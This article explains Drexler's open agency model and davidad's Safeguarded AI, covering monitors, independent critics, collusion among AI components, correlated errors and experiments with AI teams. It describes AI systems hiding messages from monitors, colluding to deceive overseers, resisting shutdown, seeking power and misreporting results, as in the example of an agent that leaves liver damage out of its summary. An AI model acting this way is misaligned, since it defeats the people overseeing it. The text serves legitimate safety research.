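# Open agency architectures: Drexler's open agency model and davidad's Safeguarded AI proposal

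## Background: one powerful agent or an organisation of limited AI components

An open agency divides work into separate AI roles, such as proposing plans, criticising them, carrying them out and monitoring the results, under the direction of people. It is an alternative to a unitary agent, which is a single AI system that holds goals, forms plans internally and acts on them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, developed the idea over several years at the University of Oxford. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, gave it a mathematical form in which software checks what an AI would do against an explicit description of the world before the AI may act. Since 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has backed davidad's version under the name Safeguarded AI.

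### The unitary agent and its hidden plans

In AI safety, an agent is a system that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings with some independence. Agency comes in degrees. An image classifier has almost none, since it returns a label and stops, while a program that books travel, answers messages and chooses its own next step has much more.

The worry about very capable agents predates current AI technology. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, recalls a conversation from around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who chaired Drexler's doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt, as a subgoal, turning the resources of the universe into computers. The goal of playing chess isn't hostile to people, but more computing power improves play, and a good enough planner would discover that. Money, influence and staying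 switched on are similarly useful for almost any goal that has no natural stopping point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the problem in detail in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Drexler's 2015 report took as its starting point.

Hidden plans make the problem worse. *The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) describes a unitary agent's plans as internal, perhaps impossible to interpret, and "in effect secret". Suppose a company asks such an agent to build a factory. The company's managers can see each purchase and contract, but nobody can read the plan beforehand, because it exists only as numerical activity inside a large neural network. If the agent orders extra computers, the managers cannot tell from the order whether the computers are for the factory or for some other aim. Asking the agent does not help much, because an agent with a reason to conceal its aims has the same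 reason to give a reassuring answer. The managers also cannot count on correcting the agent later, because a goal-driven agent may defend its goals against change. People may get only one chance to set the goals of an agent powerful enough to dominate.

People still disagree about how likely such an agent is to arise. Drexler instead asked whether anyone needs to build one to get the benefits of very capable AI.

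### Drexler's specialists and services

Drexler's 2015 report, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), deliberately assumes bad conditions. In its scenario, AI systems can already improve AI systems quickly, nobody understands their inner workings, commercial pressure guarantees that people will use them, and no full solution to controlling superintelligent agents is ready. The danger is that unguided improvement produces a system that gains broad knowledge of the world, forms long-range goals, plans on a global scale and acts. Drexler proposed interrupting that sequence near its beginning by controlling what the system knows.

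Developers first use the improving AI to rewrite a learning system so that it is as small as possible while still able to learn. (The "MDL" of the title stands for minimum description length, a measure of size.) Compression removes vocabulary, history and geography, which take up room and can be learned later. It should also remove any detailed plan for the outside world, since such a plan must contain facts about that world. Developers then teach copies of this nearly empty learner one narrow subject each, using material they have audited, and restart each copy from a saved state after every task so that nothing carries over to the next. Finally, they join the specialists into a larger system.

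Drexler's worked example is engineering design. A "chat-and-sketch" program discusses requirements with the users, and a second component turns the conversation into a formal physical description of the task. Generators produce candidate designs, evaluators test and score them with the help of simulation, and a curator stores the good ones in a catalogue for reuse. Separate components handle conversation and engineering, and the engineering components receive little besides physical descriptions. A component that specialises in hypersonic aircraft can be superb at its work without knowing anything about language or politics.

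This design was theoretical, and Drexler acknowledged its weaknesses. Someone could combine safe specialists into an unsafe whole. It can be very hard to judge how much a system might infer from the little it has learned. Circuit design and strategic planning also lie on one continuum of reasoning from ends to means, so there is no obvious line between a tool and an agent. Rather than limit what their systems know, developers have since trained their most capable models on enormous quantities of text.

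*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) no longer relied mainly on the systems' ignorance. Its central concept was the service, a task that a system performs for a client and that ends in a bounded output. The main example is language translation, which ends when the system delivers the translated text. Deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would improve a system's translations, but Drexler argued that it need not make the system a strategist. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, its computation is concentrated on translating, with none left over for scheming.

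Drexler argues that a collection of bounded AI services is general if it can supply a new service whenever someone needs one, even if no single service is general. Drexler expects advances in AI to let people automate human tasks bit by bit, including the tasks of AI research and therefore the development of new services. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides, explains that comprehensiveness plays the role in CAIS that generality plays in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

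In this picture, AI can still improve AI quickly, but it does so through a research enterprise in which stable systems build other stable systems, so no system has to rewrite itself. There are also agents, which "are products", as Drexler said in his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018). Developers make them for particular jobs and can test them before release. Self-driving cars show the separation between development and use. A central team can learn from millions of miles of pooled driving a day, while the individual car only drives.

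A bounded task is weaker evidence of a bounded system than the translation example suggests. Optimisation removes activity the task does not need only if it is thorough and measures the right thing. A network trained imperfectly on short episodes might still acquire aims that extend beyond them, and the definition of a service does not rule this out. Drexler's 2019 report has a chapter on the model's risks, including that AI services could help bad actors or speed up the building of dangerous agents. It also lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

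CAIS was also partly a forecast, and the workshop slides describe it as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler (2023) judged that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though large language models, which learn by predicting text, were far from anything he had anticipated. That judgement is generous on at least one point, because the 2019 report suggests there would be a great variety of specialised products, whereas a few companies trained large general models and used each for translation, programming and conversation. In his open agency post, Drexler adapts to this by placing the separation between roles, and allows that a large and arbitrarily capable model might fill any or all of them.

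### A world model, a specification and a proof

As a further safeguard, davidad wanted a mathematical guarantee, before an AI acts, that its actions will stay within agreed limits. Understanding the proposal requires three ideas from engineering and logic, which can all be explained using the example of a lift.

A world model is an explicit mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world responds to a system's actions. For a very simple lift, the model needs to record only whether the doors are open or closed and whether the car is moving or still, which gives four possible states. The model also lists the actions that the controller, the program that runs the lift, can take to change the state, which are opening the doors, closing them, starting the car and stopping it.

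A specification is a precise statement of what must be true. The lift's specification is that the car must never move with its doors open, which forbids one of the four states.

A formal proof about a program is a chain of machine-checkable steps showing that the program meets its specification in every case the model allows. Suppose a lift's controller starts the car only when the doors are closed, and opens the doors only when the car is still. The lift begins at rest with its doors closed, which is an acceptable state. It could go from an acceptable state to the forbidden one, moving with its doors open, only if the controller opened the doors while the car was moving or started the car while the doors were open. The controller does neither, so the lift never enters the forbidden state, whatever buttons people press and in whatever order. The proof covers every trip the model allows, including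 those that ten thousand test rides could miss.

However, the proof applies only to the model, where nothing but the controller can open the lift's doors. If a passenger can force them apart between floors, the real lift can move with its doors open, even though the proof contains no mistake. The engineer can fix this by adding the passenger to the model, confirming that the proof now fails, and fitting a device that cuts the motor when the doors part. Since such devices also break, a realistic specification would limit the probability of failure, for instance by requiring that the chance of the car moving with open doors in a given year stay below one in a million. The engineer also has to specify what the lift must do, because a lift that never leaves the ground floor would meet the safety specification.

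The same dependence explains why davidad's proposal needs a model of the world. Some properties of a program can be proved from its inputs and outputs alone, such as that a lift's controller never sends "start" while the door sensor reads "open". But whether the lift car moves with its doors open depends on the doors, motors and people. davidad (2024) explains in *Safeguarded AI* that a proof of physical safety first requires a specification of what may happen in the environment, which in turn requires a mathematical model of that environment. Building one takes an afternoon for a lift, but is a research problem for an electricity grid controlled by a neural network. Much of the disagreement about the proposal concerns how far such modelling can go.

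Most safety work on current AI is prosaic oversight, which means trying to make models of the present kind safe by training, testing and supervising them, without a formal model of the world. Its evidence comes largely from samples of behaviour. Developers test a model on a finite set of prompts, or ask skilled users to try to make it fail, and draw conclusions from the failures they find.

Davidad objects that such tests can reveal a problem, but finding no failures gives little confidence about prompts that nobody tried. He would prefer a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every starting condition in a stated range, much as the lift proof holds for every order of button presses. Somebody then has to state the range correctly, which is the same problem as in the example of the passenger and the doors.

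### How the two proposals developed

The two lines of work overlap in time and share a name. The main dates are these:

- April 2015: Drexler's report on narrow specialists.
- January 2019: Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which already contains a chapter arguing that users can prevent collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems.
- Late 2022: Drexler's post *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, which develops that argument.
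- 20 December 2022: davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, sets out a first draft of a design that keeps modelling, planning and acting apart.
- 22 February 2023: Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*.
- February 2024: the first version of davidad's programme thesis for ARIA.
- May 2024: davidad and colleagues publish *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a framework for approaches that combine a world model, a specification and a means of checking one against the other.
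- May 2026: Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, presents the second version of the thesis, with more weight on tools for checking software and on cybersecurity.

LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture*, an index page on the online forum where both open agency posts appeared, dates davidad's post two months before Drexler's, but davidad's idea drew on Drexler's earlier work. The two had been colleagues at FHI, and Drexler had by then spent more than seven years writing about how to compose capable systems out of limited parts. Davidad added the mathematics: the explicit world model, the formal specification and the proof.

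The name has caused some confusion. "Open Agency Architecture", often shortened to OAA, was originally the name of davidad's specific design, while Drexler's "open agency" covers any arrangement of this general kind, with or without proofs. In March 2024 davidad added a note to the original post, saying that the ARIA thesis had made it largely outdated and giving up OAA as a proper noun. In the same note, davidad still described Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture in the general sense. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, davidad has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, now directs it.

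## Drexler's open agency: separate roles for proposing, judging and acting

Drexler's 2023 post defines an open agency by comparing it with a unitary agent on four points.

| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The agent holds them internally, and by default they include gaining power | People supply them as prompts to several different generative models |
| Plans | The agent forms them internally, perhaps in a form nobody can read | The models write alternatives, and independent critics help to select one |
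| Actions | The agent carries them out, possibly against opposition | Various task-focused agents carry them out in small steps |
| Control | People face a powerful agent that may deceive them | Independent monitors assess the results and guide changes to the plan |

A generative model produces text, images or designs in response to a prompt. If a user asks for a plan ten times, it can write ten different plans, and the user may keep one or none. Drexler builds on the fact that writing a plan doesn't commit anyone to carrying it out, and that people normally discard most outputs.

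### A worked example: developing a drug

Drexler names drug development as a task that suits the open agency model. Suppose a company wants a drug for patients whose high blood pressure does not respond to existing treatments. Its managers write a prompt that gives the aim, a budget of £40 million, a four-year deadline, a list of failed approaches and a rough sketch of one that looks promising. They send it to five generative models, which return forty plans in total. Some plans start from a new molecule, others from an old drug for a different disease.

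Other models then criticise the plans. One looks for likely side effects, another recalculates the costs, and a third assumes that the plan's author meant harm and looks for how the plan would cause it. Thirty-five plans are dropped, and the critics explain the strengths and weaknesses of the other five to the managers, who choose one. *Role Architectures* (Drexler, 2023), a follow-up published five weeks after the first post, assigns the choice to humans and has AI evaluate and explain the options.

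The managers approve only the first stage of the plan, which allows £2 million and six months for making and testing 200 molecules. One agent orders the chemicals, another runs the laboratory robots, and a third analyses the measurements. Each has a defined task, a spending limit and a date on which it stops. A separate monitoring system compares the agents' reports with the bank records and the raw data.

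Suppose the best molecule lowers blood pressure but damages liver cells, and the analysing agent leaves the liver damage out of its summary. The monitor finds the discrepancy in the raw data. The managers replace the agent, send the new results to the generators and ask for revised plans, which might involve altering the molecule, switching to the second-best one or stopping the project. If the managers stop the project, they will have lost six months and £2 million.

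Drexler argues that the work should be divided this way because large projects need many skills, coordinated over time, from people who must account to one another. Merging planning, deciding, acting, reporting and auditing into one opaque process would have major drawbacks, and Drexler thinks any gain in simplicity would be illusory. He accepts that a unitary agent may be both efficient and harmless for tasks like driving a car or playing a board game, where one person acts alone and decides quickly.

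### One model can fill every role

An open agency separates roles but not necessarily systems, so the drug company might need only one very capable AI model. That model could write the plans, criticise them, carry them out and audit the results, with a separate session and different instructions for each task.

*Role Architectures* argues that a model able to do every part of a task also makes the task easy to divide into roles. A new role may need only a new prompt, and the model can help design the arrangement. If a role needs extra training, one round of training can serve many copies, whereas human employees must each be trained. Cross-checks require computing time rather than salaries.

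Drexler also argues that separating roles is compatible with the "bitter lesson" of machine learning, which is that simple, general methods have tended to beat elaborate ones as computing power grew. He says the lesson concerns how people build models, and that a general model still needs different instructions for different jobs.

When one model fills all the roles, the separation between them depends on what passes from session to session. Drexler wants tasks to be episodic, meaning each starts from the same fixed model, receives designated inputs, can take only a limited set of actions and leaves nothing behind. Even a four-year plan can come from a short session that ends when the plan is complete.

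Memory weakens this separation. A drug project needs records that last for years, and a model could use them to leave messages for a later session. Drexler would keep these records in a form that people can audit, but concedes that this may be difficult and could make the system less capable. Copies of one model may also share blind spots or aims, which would make them worse critics of one another.

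### Four safety problems, restated

The post restates four standard AI safety problems in a line or two each. Each restatement is an implicit argument whose premises could be false.

Corrigibility means accepting correction, including a change of goals or a shutdown. The argument is that a generative planner gets its goal from a prompt. If it has no lasting goal of its own, people can change its goal by writing a different prompt, and it has no reason to resist.

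The weak premise is that the planner has no lasting goal. *Role Architectures* acknowledges that training a model on people's ratings of its answers could give it strong and possibly perverse preferences. It also warns that language models have learned from stories in which AIs seek world domination, and can readily play such roles. A model with a lasting preference could write plans that serve that preference, whatever the prompt asks for.

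The organisation as a whole might resist change even if none of its components does. One commenter on Drexler's post pointed out that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, and that their goals can be notoriously hard to change. In the drug company, contracts, staff and reputations will soon depend on the chosen plan, which could make it harder to change.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler replies that sensible plans always include plans for revising them, so corrigibility is built in. But those provisions work only if the agents carrying out the plan follow them. This leaves the problem of stopping an AI that resists being stopped, although that is easier to manage when the AI controls one laboratory for six months than when it runs the whole company.

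The argument about interpretability is stronger. One model writes a plan and other components act on it, so the plan must leave the neural network in a form those components can use as instructions. Critics can also reject any plan that comes with a poor explanation. People can therefore find out what the agency is about to do.

People who read the messages between an open agency's components may still not learn why it acts as it does. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) compares an open agency to a corporation, which is easier to understand than a human brain because its employees write memos about their plans. The memos help only if they are faithful, meaning they reflect what drives the corporation's behaviour. Carlsmith notes that the written reasoning of AI models is already often unfaithful, and that components could hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text.

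In a reply to a reader who raised a similar worry, Drexler agreed that using human language does not ensure that people can understand what AI systems tell one another. But he argued that interpretability matters more for the proposals than for the processes that produce them. Suppose one of the drug plans includes far more computers than the chemistry needs. A critic can assess what else those computers could do, and the managers can cut the order, even if nobody knows why the generator included so many.

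This reply works when the danger is visible in the plan. A molecule that causes harm only after ten years may look like any other, so it would help to know whether the generator intended the harm. Carlsmith suggests partial remedies, such as paraphrasing the messages between components to destroy hidden codes, altering a model's written reasoning to check whether its behaviour changes to match, and building the agency from components too limited to plot.

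Drexler's argument about power seeking relies on budgets and deadlines, which give each task a stopping point that an open-ended goal lacks. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his retrospective essay from the winter of 2025–26, adds that doing a bounded task well means using as few resources as possible.

The commenter who raised the ant colonies objected that people can give a unitary agent a budget and a deadline too, and that any sensible developer would make it write out its plans. Both points are correct, and they weaken the contrast in Drexler's post. The open agency adds enforcement by someone else. In the drug example, the agents that spend the money do not keep the accounts. If the company gave a unitary agent an outside auditor, independent critics and approval in stages, it would have built most of an open agency around it. The two therefore differ in degree, depending on how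 many of these checks are outside the agent's control.

Extra resources can also be useful for a task with a deadline. A four-year drug project would probably go better with twice the money, and another commenter on Drexler's post expected immense pressure towards larger budgets inside an open agency. If managers compare plans by their predicted results, they will tend to favour the expensive ones. The agency could grow in this way even if none of its components sought power.

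In discussing alignment (getting AI to pursue what people want), Drexler contrasts having a single chance to set a dominant agent's goals with continually directing many systems. The second approach assumes that no single step does irreparable harm, that mistakes show up before the next step, and that people can still change course. *Role Architectures* calls for limiting the stakes of every proposal, evaluation and action. If the stakes are limited, Drexler thinks people can safely use models that usually do roughly what they want but occasionally make serious mistakes.

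The condition holds for laboratory tests on 200 molecules but less well for a trial in people, and selling a drug to millions of patients can do great harm before anyone notices. Drexler's critic argued that people might have only one chance to deploy a highly capable open agency, just as they might with an agent. Dividing the roles does not make such a step reversible. Drexler claims only that the division makes imperfect alignment techniques more effective and failures less catastrophic, and the drug example supports that claim.

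### How much people steer by choosing

Another reader of Drexler's post doubted that choosing among proposals gives people much control. Picking one plan out of *N* conveys log₂ *N* bits about what the chooser wants. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Someone who read four billion plans and picked the best would convey about 32 bits, or four bytes. A plan for an advanced task contains kilobytes at least, so almost all of its content would come from the generator.

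The reader suggested asking people to compare two plans at a time, and using each answer to produce the next pair. Comparing four billion plans this way would yield two billion bits. On a more realistic scale, a manager who reads 64 plans conveys 6 bits by picking one, or up to 32 bits by judging them in 32 successive pairs.

The calculation leaves out the prompt, the managers' questions and their requests for revision, which can each carry far more information than the final choice. One bit is also enough to reject a dangerous plan if somebody recognises the danger. But the calculation shows that generating and discarding many proposals is a weak means of control on its own. Most of the managers' control in the drug example comes from what they write before and after they choose.

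### The economic pull towards unitary agents

Even if open agencies are safer, people may prefer something faster. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper, describes the appeal of AI agents as getting tasks done "more cheaply, quickly, and at greater scale". An open agency has to run several generators and critics, and wait while people decide. One supporter in the comments on Drexler's post guessed that the checking would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. A more sceptical reader doubted that an open agency could react quickly enough to defeat a hostile AI.

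Carlsmith expects open agency to carry a significant "tax" eventually. Developers could probably reach a given level of ability sooner and more cheaply if they trained the whole system together, let its parts share a memory that people cannot read, and did not require readable reasoning. Carlsmith expects the tax to be larger when developers make more of the important thinking happen in readable text.

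The extra cost may be worth paying in some cases. Customers may want AI they can inspect and redirect, even if they don't fear catastrophe. The supporter who guessed at the hardware costs thought the market would be any use of AI where the user is accountable for harm. Carlsmith adds that even occasional, very expensive work from a trustworthy AI could be valuable if people used it for safety research.

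These replies are convincing for a drug company, which has to show regulators its evidence before it can sell anything. They are much less convincing where speed makes money and the harm falls on other people. Drexler does not assume that everyone will choose open agencies, and says that safety plans must account for dangerous agents, whether autonomous or directed by humans. His remedy is defensive systems that together would make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve. He believes this does not require a world-dominating AI, but may require difficult human coordination.

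### Drexler's later essays

Drexler has developed these ideas in the newsletter *AI Prospects* since 2024. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* renames the pattern the "agency architecture", though Drexler remarks that the idea is so general and intuitive that it should hardly need a name. The article also adds competition to each role. Generators compete to write the best plans and critiques, advisers compete to find problems, and the agents that carry out the plan compete to deliver reliable results on time and within budget.

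The larger change is in Drexler's explanation of why AI systems need not have goals of their own. The 2023 posts relied on the fact that language models learned by predicting text. Developers have since trained models extensively by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks, so that explanation no longer covers the systems people use. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) instead argues that developers select AI systems for how well they perform tasks, whereas evolution selected organisms for survival. Drexler calls the result "responsive agency", which means applying intelligence when given a prompt or a role.

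Selection for performance removes one source of a survival drive, but something similar may still arise, since a system that learns to finish long tasks may also learn to get around whatever interrupts them. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* concedes that the earlier essay's title leaves out important qualifiers. It lists deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, among the remaining risks. Drexler regards these risks as problems of engineering and governance, not inevitable results of high capability.

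The *Framework* essay draws together 27 articles. Drexler says that Anthropic's Claude identified and summarised their core before Drexler steered the revisions and edited the text. The essay and the rest of the series have had a mixed reception. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, presented Drexler's thinking as a case for designing the institutions that direct AI. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, praises Drexler's vision of the future as legible and compelling, but in its LessWrong comments one reader complained that a piece from the newsletter consisted mostly of vague metaphors and explained nothing mechanistically.

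The complaint has some merit as a criticism of *Framework*. *Framework* argues that a sound structure can produce trustworthy results from untrustworthy components, but it doesn't estimate how many critics this requires, how often each can fail or how independent they must be. Without these estimates, nobody can work out whether a particular agency is safe enough for a particular task.

### AI agents in 2025 and 2026

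*Framework* also claims that practice has moved toward Drexler's model, because systems with several components now dominate and coordinating them has become central. It cites a February 2024 article from Berkeley AI Research, which found that the best results increasingly came from such systems. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) cites a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or building AI agents. However, a system can have several components or be popular without being an open agency.

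A typical programming agent partly fits Drexler's pattern. It gets its goal from a prompt, its task usually ends when the program works, and it often writes out a plan that the user can read. However, it usually writes only one plan and then carries it out itself. The user may be able to approve each step, or may turn approval off and look only at the result. In a team of agents, a lead agent often divides the work, assigns the parts to helpers and judges their results. Even a large team is still close to a unitary agent if no person or independent critic chooses between plans.

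Drexler's claim that a reliable system can have unreliable parts has better evidence. Tomas Pueyo, in the newsletter *Uncharted Territories*, describes a paper on completing a million-step task without an error. The researchers broke the task into tiny pieces and had several agents vote on each one. They used a cheap, older version of ChatGPT, so the reliability came from the process rather than from an exceptional model.

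Voting can greatly reduce errors. Suppose an agent gets one step in a thousand wrong. Alone, it would make about 1,000 errors in a million steps. If five such agents vote on each step and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them fail on the same step. The chance of that is about 10 × 0.001³, or one in 100 million per step, so the group would have about a 99% chance of completing all million steps without an error.

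The calculation holds only if the agents' errors are independent and each step is small enough that most of the agents get it right. Many steps in laboratory work or accounting may meet these conditions. Choosing which drug to develop is a much larger judgement, and if all five agents have learned the same mistaken theory of the disease, they will vote for the same wrong molecule.

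## Whether AI components can be trusted to check one another

Adding critics makes an open agency safer only if they don't all miss the same dangerous plans. Suppose three AI critics read every plan at the drug company, any one of them can raise an alarm, and each misses 10% of the dangerous plans. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the dangerous plans, or one in a thousand. If they all miss the same plans, they let through 100 in a thousand, as many as a single critic would.

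Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose none of the critics has learned to recognise the kind of harm involved in 5% of dangerous plans, and each critic independently misses another 5%, for a total of 10%. Three such critics together would miss just over 5% of dangerous plans, and forty with the same gap would still miss 5%.

Critics can fail together through collusion or correlated error. Collusion is cooperation between components to deceive the people they work for. A colluding critic recognises that a plan is harmful but approves it because it expects to gain if the plan succeeds. Correlated error requires no cooperation or hidden aims. The five voting agents, for example, had all learned the same mistaken theory of a disease. Cutting off communication between critics could prevent collusion, but it wouldn't correct a mistake they already share.

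### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

Drexler disputes the assumption, held by many people in AI safety, that several superintelligent systems would join forces against humans, which would make it pointless to use one to check another. He made this argument in 2019 and again in the 2022 post *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints it. He considers when collusion would be a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligent system, and lists six conditions that help collusion and their opposites, which hinder it.

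| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and objectives | Their histories differ and their objectives conflict |
| Any two of them can communicate | Information flows only through a few limited channels |
| They interact repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little of the others |
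| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Suppose a planner at the drug company tries to get a harmful plan past 20 critics. It succeeds only if none of them objects, but it has no channel for asking them to stay silent. Each critic starts from a fixed state, reads one plan, and has no access to the others' decisions. A critic that stays silent has no assurance that the rest will, and nobody can reward it later. If each critic independently had a 90% chance of going along, the chance that all 20 would do so is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and adding critics would lower it further.

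Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to create most of these conditions. Competing proposals give better answers, varied critics catch more honest mistakes, and fixed models give more stable results.

Relying on a single refusal to ruin the scheme would produce many false alarms. If each critic also objects to 10% of good plans, 20 independent critics will raise at least one objection to 88% of them. The managers would have to read the objections and dismiss most of them, and might dismiss one that mattered.

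The argument is also in tension with Drexler's claim that a single model could fill every role. A commenter on the 2022 post thought copies of one model were reasonably likely to collude, and that nobody knew how to prevent it. Drexler replied that designers must sometimes treat several copies as one source of information, and that many roles call for systems that are not copies. An agency that relies on critics to catch a deceptive planner therefore needs more than a single model given different prompts.

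### Whether very capable systems would cooperate anyway

Another commenter saw hubris in expecting 20 systems, all much smarter than their designers, to work against one another when they could all do better by cooperating. The systems would not need to share goals to cooperate. Two systems with unrelated goals might both prefer an even chance of taking control to being switched off by people. They might not need to communicate either, if each could predict how the others would reason.

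If that is right, the 12% figure is far too low, because it depends on the critics deciding independently. Systems that know they reason alike might all collude or all refuse. Drexler answers that a superintelligent system would also infer that systems unlike itself exist, including some whose job is to expose it, and would conclude that collusion was too risky. He said that dismissing a promising approach required something like a theorem.

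Neither side has a formal proof. Pessimists assume that the systems already have far-reaching goals and can predict one another from very little information. Drexler assumes that developers can make systems differ in ways that matter and can control what information each one receives. He claims only that some arrangements would resist collusion, which leaves open how hard they would be to build.

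Davidad takes a position between them. He finds it convincing that designers could make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this takes careful design and large ensembles. He expects the probability of collusion in an unconstrained two-player game, such as a debate between two AIs, to approach 1 as the players become superintelligent. His 2022 design follows this reasoning by having a large ensemble of AI systems estimate the state of the world, partly to make it harder for them to collude in misreporting it. Elsewhere he gives AI systems jobs in which they can slow down a proof checker but cannot make it accept a false proof.

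### Experiments with AI sellers

Researchers have tested some of Drexler's conditions on current models by having them set prices. Sellers make more money if they all keep prices high than if they compete, but each has an incentive to undercut the rest.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, told language models to maximise a seller's profit over many rounds and gave them no way to communicate. Two sellers with long time horizons settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when one seller had a short time horizon, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's prices. With three sellers the markup rose to 36%, but it fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the large model led and the small one followed.

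Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used the cheapest models from four companies as sellers in four-seller markets. On a scale where 0 is the profit of competing sellers and 1 is the profit of a monopoly, all-Gemini markets scored 0.72 and all-Claude markets scored 0.79, but a market with two of each scored 0.92. A market with one model from each company scored 0.02, compared with an average of 0.40 for the single-model markets, but this difference lost statistical significance once Lee corrected for testing several mixtures.

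These results support Drexler's view that conflicting objectives, unequal information and larger numbers make collusion harder, though for numbers the support starts at four sellers. But variety can help collusion if one system becomes a natural leader, so buying models from two companies is not enough to prevent it. The sellers also met for many rounds and could see past prices, an advantage Drexler would deny to AI critics. On the other hand, holding a price is much simpler than hiding a dangerous plan.

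### Models that make the same mistakes

There is much more evidence about correlated error, and it is less favourable to open agencies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far the mistakes of different models overlap. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the measure has to remove that agreement:

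similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version of the similarity measure, two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for the models' confidence.

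Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a second experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model 41%.

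This undermines the premise that critics err independently, and the hope that progress in AI will make them do so. Better critics miss fewer flaws, but three that all miss the same 1% of dangerous plans are worse than three that each miss 10% independently, because the latter would together miss only 0.1%. However, the study measured similarity on multiple-choice questions and did not establish what causes it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found the same pattern among more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

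Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how often AI judges on a panel make mistakes on the same items. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 items, but they were all wrong on 51.

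By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent votes. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, that is 9 / 4.12, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more such judges could never raise the number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. With the same correlation, two of the drug company's critics would both miss 4.5% of dangerous plans, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

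The correlation between models' errors varies with the task and the models chosen. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each individual judge.

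Majority voting also makes poor use of critics. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right. An open agency could use correct minority answers, because its critics give reasons and a person can investigate a lone objection. This helps only if the person can tell the one good objection from the many bad ones.

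### Teams in which nobody checks

A team can also fail because its members leave the checking to someone else. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical guidelines less well. Agents working on one part of a problem overlooked ethical limits that applied to the whole problem, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

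Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one task, the AI had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible with the data provided, so the AI had to choose what to sacrifice. The researchers gave the task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

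With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own, or even in a team on another task, was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in a team on a given task.

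In the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program less often, noticed less often that it would harm patients, and tried less often to fix it when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but for much less of the gap in the news task. The programmers mostly kept to their assigned parts, which is how Drexler wants the components of an open agency to behave.

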